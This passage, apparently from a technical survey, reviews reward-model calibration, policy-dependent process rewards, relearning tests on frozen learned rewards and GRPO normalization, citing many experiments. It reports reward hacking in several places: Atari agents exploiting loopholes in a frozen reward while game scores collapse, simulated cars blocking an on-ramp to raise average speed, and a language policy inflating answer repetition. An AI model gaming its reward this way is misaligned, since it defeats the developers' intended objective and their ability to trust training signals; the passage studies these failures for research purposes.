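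Accuracy measures only how often the model chooses correctly, regardless of its confidence. Ranking depends only on the order of the scores. The usual measure of ranking for single responses is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance.

A reward model can rank responses perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that changing the scores without changing their order affects the calibration but not the ranking. For example, if three responses have a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of being correct, squaring these numbers gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which are in the same order but too low.

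A reward model can also be well calibrated without being able to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. If 47% of answers are correct, a reward model that gives every answer 0.47 has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Agnihotri and Kapoor report ECE but, for this reason, don't use it to choose between reward models.

Choosing the best of several responses requires only a correct ranking. Policy training can also depend on calibration, because the update uses the sizes of the score differences. With GRPO and no division by the standard deviation, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 produce advantages of +0.40, 0 and −0.40. Squaring the scores keeps the ranking but changes the advantages to about +0.45, −0.11 and −0.35, so training now makes the middle response less likely instead of leaving it alone.

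### Scores on different prompts

Good calibration on pairs doesn't make scores comparable across prompts, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the comparisons within that prompt unchanged. Suppose a reward model gives two recipes 6.0 and 4.5, and two answers to a legal question 1.0 and −0.5. Both gaps are 1.5, which gives 82% confidence in each case, and this may be well calibrated. But the lower-scoring recipe is 3.5 points above the higher-scoring legal answer. The Bradley-Terry formula would give 97% confidence that this recipe is better than the legal answer, which the data don't support.

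The same problem arises if a developer converts a single score into a probability of being correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor tried this with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. Its probabilities averaged 0.90 on a set of answers, but only 47% of those answers were correct. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired responses, the model chose correctly 95.1% of the time and had an ECE of 0.022 after an adjustment with 100 labelled examples. A similar adjustment reduced its ECE on the single answers from 0.455 to 0.073, but its AUROC there was only 0.708. The adjustment mostly corrected the level of the scores, and many incorrect answers still ranked above correct ones.

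*InfAlign* (2024) defines calibration differently. A calibrated score equals the response's rank among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt, so a score of 0.8 means that the response beats 80% of them. *InfAlign* tested a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data and found that the scores differed from the ranks on most of ten random prompts, and that the size of the difference varied by prompt. Ranks put all prompts on one scale, but they measure only relative quality, so the best response to a prompt gets a rank near 1 even if every response is wrong.

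On fixed benchmarks of ordinary responses, training can make a reward model's confidence quite informative. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reported that on RewardBench, a 32-billion-parameter language model had an ECE of 26.7%, a reward model of the same size had 10.6%, and a version with further training had 5.2%. *WildReward* (2026) measured confidence by the gap between two scores, and keeping only the half of the predictions with the larger gaps raised accuracy to 87%. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that among the reward models from RewardBench 2, the better calibrated ones also tended to be more accurate, but the relationship was imperfect, so a developer can't infer calibration from a leaderboard position.

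### Translated and garbled responses

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of calibration on unfamiliar responses in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They used one reward model, built on the language model DeBERTa, and a dataset of English summaries similar to its training data. Each prompt is a text to summarize, and the responses are two summaries, one of which people preferred. They machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results across the three languages.

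| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points and worsened calibration, while translating the prompts lowered accuracy by only 2 points and slightly improved calibration.

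The figures also give a rough estimate of how the model's confidence changed. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. This gives 86.8% for the English pairs and 85.7% for the translated responses, so estimated confidence fell by about 1 point while accuracy fell by 6.6 points. With translated prompts, estimated confidence fell further, to 81.1%, even though accuracy fell less.

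Translation makes a response different in only one way, so LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, raising the probability of a change in steps and repeating each test ten times. When few words were changed, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became more overconfident. When many were changed, confidence also fell sharply and came back into line with accuracy, and the ECE was even lower than on the original English text. Translated responses resembled responses with about 15% of their words changed. LeVine and colleagues suggest that the translations were less unfamiliar to DeBERTa because it had been trained on several languages before it became a reward model.

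Changes to the prompt mattered much less, and even random prompts reduced accuracy less than the researchers expected. This suggests that the reward model judged the summaries largely on their own qualities and made limited use of the source text. A confident score from such a model is weak evidence that a response fits its prompt.

The good calibration on heavily garbled text does not necessarily mean that the scores are useful. If both summaries are nonsense, their scores may be nearly equal, which gives a confidence of about 0.5. If the model is then right half the time, its ECE is close to zero, even though it picks the better summary no more often than chance. These tests also paired summaries from the same distribution, whereas in policy training one strange response can appear in a group with seven ordinary ones. What matters then is whether its score is too high relative to theirs.

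The labels are also doubtful, because the researchers kept the original preference for each pair and acknowledge that it may not hold once the text is heavily garbled. If people preferred one summary because it named the right city, and the garbling removed the city, that summary is still labeled as better even though nothing in the text supports the choice. Accuracy on such pairs must fall toward 50%, however good the reward model is.

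LeVine and colleagues don't claim that random word changes represent any real shift, and such changes are a poor guide to the text a policy may find by optimizing a score. Zhang and colleagues found that leading reward models can score meaningless text above good reference answers, so confidence doesn't always fall when text stops making sense. The worrying part of the pattern, overconfidence on slightly odd responses, has better support because the translated summaries still had a meaning to compare. But it also comes from one small reward model and one kind of task. LeVine and colleagues also adapt a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, which is a separate way to find doubtful scores.

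### When the right score depends on the policy

Many process reward models predict the probability that the policy will reach a correct answer if it continues from the current step. This probability depends on the policy, unlike the correctness of a finished answer. A strong policy may correctly complete a partial solution that a weak one would get wrong, so a score for the same text can be right for one policy and wrong for another.

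Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of such a score into two parts:

$$r(c) - q_2(c) = \big[r(c) - q_1(c)\big] + \big[q_1(c) - q_2(c)\big]$$

Here $c$ is the partial solution, $r(c)$ is its score, $q_1(c)$ is the chance of success for the policy that produced the training labels, and $q_2(c)$ is the chance of success for the policy now being scored. If $r(c) = 0.75$, $q_1(c) = 0.70$ and $q_2(c) = 0.40$, the total error is 0.35, of which 0.05 is the reward model's own error and 0.30 comes from the change of policy.

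Qiao and colleagues measured these errors on mathematics problems with images. With the policy used to produce the labels, the errors centred on zero for a familiar dataset but were much larger for geometry problems from a dataset left out of training. The researchers then estimated a smaller policy's chance of success by sampling 16 continuations of each partial solution. The scores were too high on average for this policy, and the excess was larger on an unfamiliar set of problems. The result on the unfamiliar set mixes both parts of the error, since the problems and the policy were both new.

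In reinforcement learning, the second part could have the opposite sign. If a policy becomes better at finishing solutions than the policy that produced the labels, scores based on the labeling policy's chances of success will be too low.

Park and colleagues measured the calibration of a leading process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on partial solutions from six language models. They sampled many continuations to estimate each model's true chance of success.

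| Model being scored | ECE on MATH500 | ECE on AIME 2024–25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.236 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.284 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.401 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.355 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.476 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.508 |

MATH500 resembles the reward model's training problems, while AIME is a harder competition. Most of the errors were overestimates. Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation gets worse with weaker models and harder problems. The pattern for harder problems holds in five of the six models. The pattern for weaker models holds on MATH500 but not on AIME, where the weakest model has the lowest ECE and R1-Qwen-7B, which has the highest solve rate, has the highest ECE. One possible reason is that a stronger model's failed solutions look more convincing.

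Park and colleagues then retrained the reward model's output layer to predict a range of success rates instead of a single score. This reduced the ECE for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME from 0.508 to 0.069. For Llama-3.2-1B it fell to 0.004, but that model solves only about 0.4% of the AIME problems, so a constant prediction of zero would have done about as well. A low ECE on problems that a policy almost never solves is therefore little evidence that the reward model can judge individual solutions.

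Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found direct evidence that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to detect. They used 15 language models both to solve problems and to judge solutions without a reference answer. Judges rejected wrong solutions much less often when they came from strong models than from weak ones. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, in this work, the share of wrong answers the judge rejected fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models that wrote them became stronger. The difficulty of a problem mainly affected how judges treated correct solutions, which they accepted less often on hard problems.

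A judge can lose this ability while its positive verdicts remain about as reliable. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct answers from both the weak and the strong model. If half the weak model's answers are correct and the judge rejects 68% of the wrong ones, 74% of the accepted answers are correct. If 80% of the strong model's answers are correct and the judge rejects only 17% of the wrong ones, 81% of the accepted answers are correct. A stated confidence of 0.8 in an accepted answer would be roughly calibrated in both cases. But the judge accepts 83% of the strong model's wrong answers, almost as many as the 90% of correct ones, so the policy can learn little from its verdicts about which answers to repeat.

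### Calibration during a training run

Zhou and colleagues compared separate, finished models, whereas reinforcement learning changes one model continuously. *Checking the Checkers* found that almost every published error rate for verifiers comes from a fixed set of outputs. *No Free Checker* (2026) reports that nobody in robotics has yet measured how a verifier that agrees with people on ordinary attempts performs on the attempts that training favours.

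Agnihotri and Kapoor measured a reward's calibration on the policy's own samples in their mathematics runs. Their judge is a 27-billion-parameter language model that is given a problem, a solution and the question of whether the final answer is correct. An extra output layer assigns a probability to each option without the model writing any text. The researchers asked the question with the options in both orders and averaged the results to cancel any preference for the first option.

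They then adjusted the probability with a method called Platt scaling:

$$r = \sigma\big(a \cdot \text{logit}(p) + b\big), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The two constants came from 1,024 labelled answers that four other language models gave to mathematics problems, and they stayed fixed during training. For this judge, $a$ was 1.036 and $b$ was −0.556, so an initial probability of 0.80 became a reward of 0.71.

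The comparison was a softmax judge, which used the same language model, prompt and adjustment procedure but took its probability from the model's ordinary next-token prediction. With this judge's constants, the adjustment turned a probability of 0.80 into 0.55. Each judge supplied the reward for its own 100-step run, and the researchers compared its scores with the answer key on all 25,600 samples.

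| Measure on the policy's samples | Calibrated judge | Softmax judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |

The calibrated judge had about half the calibration error of the softmax judge, but the difference in ranking was smaller. In groups with one correct answer out of eight, the calibrated judge gave that answer the top score 59.3% of the time and the softmax judge 52.3%, compared with 12.5% by chance.

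It isn't clear that the better calibration produced a better policy. The policy trained with the calibrated judge scored 1.3 points higher on MATH500, a difference that could be noise. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so neither judge had right and wrong answers to tell apart.

Calibration was worse on hard problems. Another run used only the 1,758 training problems that the starting policy solved in at most three of eight attempts. The calibrated judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct, and its ECE rose to 0.11. It still ranked the answers reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.89.

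A judge can become overconfident in this way without getting worse at reading solutions. Suppose 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones look right to it. If half of all answers are correct, an answer that looks right has an 80% chance of being correct, and 0.80 is the calibrated score. If only 17% are correct, the chance falls to 45%:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.17}{0.8 \times 0.17 + 0.2 \times 0.83} \approx 0.45$$

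A judge that still gives 0.80 is now overconfident by 0.35. This effect could help explain both of Agnihotri and Kapoor's results. In the sample used to set the constants, 36% of the answers were correct. The judge overestimated on the hard problems, where correct answers were rarer than that, and slightly underestimated in the main run, where they were more common. The same effect could make a fixed judge underconfident as a policy improves, even if the style of the policy's answers never changes.

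Although the judge overestimated the average, it recognized only 65% of correct answers at a cutoff of 0.5. In the hard-problem run, the reward also included partial credit for progress. It averaged 0.73 for correct answers and 0.41 for wrong ones, whereas an answer key would have given 1 and 0. The policy still improved by 1.9 points on MATH500 but finished 1.2 points behind one trained with the key, a gap too small to be conclusive.

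Calibration also varied by subject. On a separate test set covering several fields, 87% to 94% of the answers that the judge initially scored above 0.9 were correct in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following, compared with 74% in code and 76% in graduate-level science. The constants from mathematics reduced the calibrated judge's ECE in all four other fields but increased the softmax judge's in all four. For code, replacing the mathematics constants with constants from 100 labelled code answers reduced the calibrated judge's ECE from 0.142 to 0.090. Recalibration can work with few labels, but they must come from roughly the kind of answers that the judge will score.

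Agnihotri and Kapoor work at FuturixAI, the company that built the calibrated judge. The training results come from one run per reward, only on mathematics, with one small policy and a judge about 15 times its size. The ECE pools samples from the whole run, so it can't show whether calibration improved or worsened during training.

The gap between average reward and accuracy stayed steady in these runs, but a run in *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows that a steady gap is weak evidence of a sound reward. The reward came from a frozen critic, a network that estimates how well a response will score. For all 257 steps, the average reward stayed within 0.075 of the share of training answers that a verifier marked correct, yet accuracy on held-out problems fell. Meanwhile, the policy went from repeating its final answer about 2 times per response to about 68 times. Held-out accuracy correlated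 more strongly with the number of repetitions (−0.87) than with response length (−0.51), though this doesn't prove that repetition caused the decline.

For example, suppose a group has eight answers, four of them correct. The reward model gives 0.55 to four answers that repeat their conclusion and 0.45 to the four that don't, and two answers in each set are correct. The average reward is 0.5, which matches the share of correct answers, and the ECE is only 0.05. But the scores contain no information about correctness. With GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, the repetitive answers get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so the policy learns to repeat its conclusions.

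## Scoring a policy that is still bad at the task

A policy that is bad at its task has to learn from small differences between poor attempts. For example, a simulated robot has to learn that shuffling forward is better than falling over long before it can learn which way of running is best. A reward model trained on few poor attempts can't rank them reliably. Even a model that ranks them correctly may give them such similar scores that the policy has almost nothing to learn from.

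Leike and colleagues want a reward model to be accurate on situations the policy has never visited, so that it can steer the policy toward good behaviour and away from bad behaviour before the policy has tried either. They consider unfamiliar inputs a more serious problem for the reward model than for the policy. If the reward model still works, further training can sometimes repair the policy, but the policy can't be used to repair a faulty reward model.

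### Training a new policy on a frozen reward

When a reward model and a policy develop together, the policy's success doesn't prove that the reward model could train another one. To check this, researchers run a relearning test, in which they freeze the finished reward model, use its scores to train a second policy from random starting weights, and measure that policy's true reward. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* calls the first policy the sampler, because it supplies the clips for comparison, and the second the relearner. The paper argues that a method whose rewards fail this test has learned a policy rather than a reward function. That may be fine for a developer who only wants the sampler, but not for one who later wants to train a different network or use a stronger algorithm.

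Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran an early version of the test in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agents first imitated human demonstrations of nine Atari games and then trained alongside a reward model. In most runs, a program labelled pairs of 1.7-second clips according to the game's real reward, providing up to 6,800 labels per run. The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps.

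The new agent did not do significantly better than agents trained alongside their reward models in any of the nine games, even though a finished reward model should make a game easier to learn. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it found loopholes in the learned reward that raised the reward model's score while the game score collapsed. During joint training, new labels could close a loophole once the agent used it often, and Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen.

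The new agents in these games evidently received enough reward to learn from, but for the wrong things. One plausible reason is that a new agent takes a different route through the game and reaches situations that the first agent's clips never showed. These are also the three games that the researchers added because they are hard to explore, so an agent can easily miss large parts of them.

### Comparisons clustered among good attempts

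*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* tested how the choice of clips affects relearning in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. Every run used 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds, but the sampler's total practice ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, or from 20,000 to 160,000 steps per round. For each amount of practice, the researchers trained ten reward models and then five relearners on each.

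With more practice, the samplers improved but the relearners did worse, even though the number of comparisons was the same. In an example run with 8 million steps, the clips were concentrated among good attempts, while in one with 1 million steps they were spread more evenly across poor, middling and good attempts.

Suppose nearly all comparisons are between clips of fast running. The reward model can predict them well from stride length. A new policy that lies on its back and kicks has no stride, so its score depends on how the network extrapolates. If kicking backward scores slightly higher than kicking forward, the new policy starts by learning the wrong thing. The sampler never had this problem because, while it was still clumsy, it was scored by an earlier version of the reward model that had trained mostly on clumsy clips.

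Overfitting to good attempts is the researchers' hypothesis, and a more direct test would keep the 8-million-step sampler and add comparisons between poor clips. The effect didn't appear in a 10-by-10 grid where the policy has to walk from one corner to another. There, longer practice didn't significantly harm the relearners, which did slightly better than their samplers. This held even though the learned reward moved further from the true reward, by a standard distance measure, after 400,000 steps. The paper suggests that in such a small world the sampler either finds the best path or fails completely, which leaves little room for a gradual decline.

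A learned reward can be wrong in places that the comparisons barely cover, as it was in a larger grid of 20 by 20 cells. A wall with a two-cell gap divides this grid into an inside and an outside room, and the policy earns true reward for staying inside. The samplers learned to stay inside, so there were few clips of the outside room. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The network had given some outside cells spuriously high scores. When one of these scores was higher than any inside the room, the best policy under the learned reward was to leave.

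The researchers then trained five networks on resampled versions of the comparisons, put their scores on a common scale and used the average as the reward. Every relearner now did at least as well as its sampler, while the samplers themselves performed about the same as before. (Ensembles can also serve as uncertainty estimates, but here only the average mattered.)

A rough calculation shows why averaging can have such a large effect. Suppose there are 200 unvisited cells, and a network's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The largest error is then about 2.7 on average. If five networks make independent errors, averaging their scores reduces the standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, and the largest error to about 1.2. If inside cells score 2 points more than a typical outside cell, a single network almost always has a false peak outside,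 and the average almost never does. Real networks share some of their errors, so the benefit would be smaller.

Two features of the experiment make false peaks unusually harmful. The researchers calculated the relearner's best policy directly, so the relearner didn't have to find a peak by exploring. The reward network also received each cell as a separate label with no information about its neighbours, so it couldn't generalise from them to a cell in the middle of the outside room that was probably just as bad.

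### Correcting a hand-written reward

Learned rewards don't always fail the relearning test. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a flawed reward function that a person has written and learn a correction to it:

$$\hat{r}(s, a, s') = r_{\text{written}}(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s')$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next situation and $g$ a neural network. In one task, self-driving cars on a simulated highway receive a written reward for high average speed. They learn to block the on-ramp so that slower traffic can't merge. The method compares attempts by the current policy with attempts by a reference policy, which may be mediocre. The training loss discourages any correction where the written reward already ranks a pair correctly. Where the reward ranks a pair wrongly, the loss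 favours lowering the worse attempt's score over raising the better one's.

New policies trained on the repaired rewards with different random seeds came close to the best achievable performance in traffic control, insulin dosing for diabetes and setting pandemic restrictions. When training continued well beyond the length used during the repair, performance held in the traffic task, improved in the pandemic task and eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training a new policy for about as many steps as were used to train policies during the repair.

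The written part of the reward may explain the good results, since it gives an early policy some guidance where there are no comparisons. The reference policy may also help by keeping ordinary attempts in the data. The relearning test covered only repaired rewards, with three seeds per task, so it can't show whether rewards learned from scratch would have failed in the same tasks. The deterioration in the insulin task shows that a new policy can start well and still find an error in the reward later.

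### When poor attempts all get the same score

Collecting comparisons from an early policy doesn't guarantee a useful reward. Ibarz and colleagues found that without demonstrations their agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. They argue that random exploration can produce clips so similar that a person's choices between them convey little. The comparisons then don't train the reward model to distinguish the clips, even if its scores for them are roughly right.

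Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this problem through reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ across the outputs that a policy is likely to produce. For a prompt $x$, it equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independent samples:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x, y) - r(x, y'))^2\big]$$

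Suppose a reward model gives 0.9 to every working program and 0.1 to every broken one. If a policy writes a working program half the time, the variance of its rewards is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.16. If a beginner policy does so once in 10,000 attempts, the variance is about 0.000064, which is 2,500 times smaller even though the reward model makes no mistakes in either case.

Razin and colleagues prove that low variance under the starting policy $\pi_0$ makes improvement slow. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by $\gamma$. Then

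$$t_\gamma \ge C \left(\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0}[r(x, y)]\Big]\right)^{-1/3}$$

where the average covers all training prompts. The factor $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum length of an output and how strongly the network's predictions respond to its weights. If $C$ is the same for both policies in the programming example, the minimum time for the beginner is $2500^{1/3}$, or about 14, times as long. The actual time can be much longer, because the theorem gives only a lower limit.

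The reason is easiest to see in a policy that has one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each output and converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax formula. The effect of $\theta_y$ on the average reward $\bar{r}$ is

$$\frac{\partial \bar{r}}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar{r}\big)$$

This is small if the output is rare or if its score is close to the average. Treating all working programs as a single output, the result is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for the competent policy and 0.0001 × 0.8 = 0.00008 for the beginner. The squares of these derivatives, added over all outputs, can't exceed the reward variance:

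$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,(r(y) - \bar{r})^2 \le \sum_y \pi(y)\,(r(y) - \bar{r})^2$$

If the reward variance is tiny, every part of the update is tiny. The proof for language models also shows that the gradient can't grow rapidly when the variance is low, so a quick recovery is impossible. Both the true reward and the learned one improve slowly, since a policy that barely changes can't improve much by any measure.

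### More accurate, but slower

A more accurate reward model can train a policy less effectively. Suppose the true rewards for four answers are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. One reward model gives them 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503, so it ranks all six pairs correctly. Another gives them 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 1, so it ranks only three pairs correctly. If the policy sometimes produces the best answer, training with the second model raises that answer's probability much faster.

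Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for policies with one adjustable number per output. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to succeed, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can succeed in a time at most proportional to $1/\pi_0(y)$. Here $y$ is a good output that the reward model scores highly, and $\pi_0(y)$ is the initial policy's probability of producing it. This guarantee is weak for a policy that rarely produces good outputs. If the probability is one in 10,000, the time limit is 5,000 times as long as at one in two. The result also doesn't apply to choosing among several finished responses, where no reward model does better than a perfectly accurate one.

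To test this consequence, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model already trained on examples of instruction following. A larger reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's labels, varying the share of prompts whose response pairs came from the starting policy rather than from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts. They put all the reward models on the same overall scale before training the policy.

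| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with half its prompts flattened | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

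The flattened model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, one of the learned models even worked better than ArmoRM. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. With longer training, however, the true reward levelled off sooner with the learned models and could fall.

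These correlations make accuracy look less useful than it probably is. Among the five learned models, accuracy on the policy's outputs and variance fall together, so the table can't separate their effects. The negative correlation depends on the flattened model, which is perfectly accurate by construction but gives almost no signal on half the prompts. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of reward models can change the relationship with accuracy. In three similar experiments with the smaller Pythia-1B, the correlation between variance and true gain was only 0.26 to 0.41.

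The experiments also suggest that a reward model's scores may vary less when a policy's outputs don't resemble its training data. With Pythia-1B, the scores from the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback had a variance of 0.374 when the starting policy had been trained on a different dataset, and 0.746 when the policy had been trained on UltraFeedback too. But the reward model's accuracy on those outputs barely changed, from 55.3% to 56.7%, so a wider spread of scores doesn't necessarily mean they are more accurate.

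### Different beginners, different teachers

The second consequence is that no reward model is best for every starting policy. Suppose a problem has two good proofs, one algebraic and one geometric. One reward model gives a high score only to the algebraic proof, and another only to the geometric one. A policy that sometimes tries algebra but almost never geometry learns quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy with the opposite tendencies.

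Razin and colleagues trained several small language models with four public reward models. The table gives the gain in true reward, measured in standard deviations of the scores for the starting policy's outputs.

| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (RewardBench 90.9) | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
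| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was best for only one of the three policies. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly the best for Llama-3.2-1B but produced the smallest gain for its instruction-tuned version.

Variance explains only part of this pattern. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all three policies and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was the least accurate on the policies' outputs, and little of the gain carried over to the true reward. For Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest variance of the four, at 0.405, yet it did better than GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which had a variance of 0.528 and the same accuracy on the policy's outputs. Reward variance is more useful for identifying a signal that is too weak than for choosing between reward models whose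 signals are all reasonably strong.

### Rescaling a flat signal

An obvious objection is that GRPO already solves the problem by dividing by the standard deviation. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 become advantages of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

The share of noise in such an update depends on the prompt. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as a true value plus random noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. On a prompt where the true values have a standard deviation of 0.1, noise accounts for about 1% of the variance in the scores. On a prompt where a weak policy's attempts are all about equally bad, and their true values have a standard deviation of 0.005, noise accounts for 80%. Dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores gives both prompts equal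 weight in the update.

Sampling more attempts can average out the noise, but it takes many when the reward variance is low. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the error in GRPO's update for a prompt can't fall below a limit proportional to $1/(K \cdot \text{Var})$, where $K$ is the number of attempts and $\text{Var}$ is the reward variance. If the variance is 100 times smaller, all else equal, the policy needs 100 times as many attempts to keep the same limit.

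Even without noise, the division doesn't fully restore the signal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) analyses rewards of 0 and 1. If a share $p$ of the group is correct, GRPO's update is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)} \times (\text{average direction for correct outputs} - \text{average direction for wrong ones})$$

An output's direction is the change in the policy's weights that would make the output more likely. Without the division, the first factor is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate. When $p$ falls from one half to one eighth, this factor shrinks by 34% with the division and by 56% without it. A policy that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts gets no correct answer in 99.2% of groups of eight, and the division can't help with those groups.

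Groups in which every attempt fails can harm training if the reward has a second, minor part. Suppose a task gives 1 for success and up to 0.01 for predicting what will happen next. If all four attempts fail and only one earns the 0.01, its advantage is +1.73, the same as if it had been the only success. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied language-model agents on long tasks with rare success and found that small additional rewards could dominate training in this way. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation changed the effect from catastrophic to benign.

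The evidence doesn't support dropping the division in every case. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) gives the usual argument for keeping it, that evening out the prompts makes training more stable. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, removing it improved results when scores were continuous and noisy but had little effect when they were sparse and free of noise. *GDPO* (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, using one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Without the division, the share of outputs in the correct format fell from 76% to 0%, averaged over five runs, while accuracy changed by about one point. Normalizing each reward separately before combining them worked best, with 81% of outputs in the correct format.

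Razin and colleagues warn that multiplying all scores by a constant increases the noise in the estimated update, and it didn't change the trends in preliminary tests. They also rescaled every reward model to have the same average variance at the start of training. Training still tended to raise scores more with the models that had shown more variance on the original scale, with a correlation of 0.94. Uniform rescaling therefore doesn't remove the differences between reward models. But the result also suggests that average variance isn't the whole explanation, since it was equal for all of them after rescaling.

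When the comparison of public reward models was repeated with GRPO, the best choice again depended on the policy. Training sampled two outputs per prompt. With only two outputs, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation gives them equal and opposite advantages of a fixed size, whatever the gap between their scores. The differences between these runs may therefore reflect how well each reward model ranked the policy's outputs rather than how far apart it scored them.

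### From control tasks to language models

The HalfCheetah problem rarely arises in its original form with language models, because they can already write when reinforcement learning starts and the first comparisons are usually between their own responses.

A similar situation could arise if a developer collected comparisons over many rounds from an improving policy, then used the final reward model to train a smaller or older policy. That policy's mistakes might be rare in the data, as clumsy movements were in the clips from the 8-million-step samplers. Malik and colleagues' experiments with ready-made reward models are the closest evidence so far, but the trouble appeared only after training began. That is closer to what happened in the frozen Atari games than to an unskilled policy receiving meaningless scores.

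The two-room result is also harder to apply to language models. A reward model built on a pretrained language model treats similar sentences alike, so its scores for unfamiliar text are less arbitrary than scores for unvisited cells. False peaks still exist, as Zhang and colleagues showed with gibberish, but a policy that writes fluent English may be unlikely to produce gibberish early in training. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* makes only cautious claims even about other control tasks. HalfCheetah's true reward is close to a linear function of the robot's measurements, and the paper leaves open whether the failures in Atari have the same cause and whether ensembles or less sampler practice would help at a larger scale.

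The problem of a flat signal applies more directly to language models, because the theorem covers any policy that chooses its outputs through a softmax, as they do, and the experiments used them. Pretraining helps only if it leaves the policy able to do some of the task. The general-purpose model in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* couldn't, and policies first trained on examples did better on syntax, much as demonstrations made progress possible in Montezuma's Revenge.

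## Over-scoring, under-scoring and the course of training

GRPO compares each output with the others in its group, so the effect of a scoring error also depends on those other outputs.

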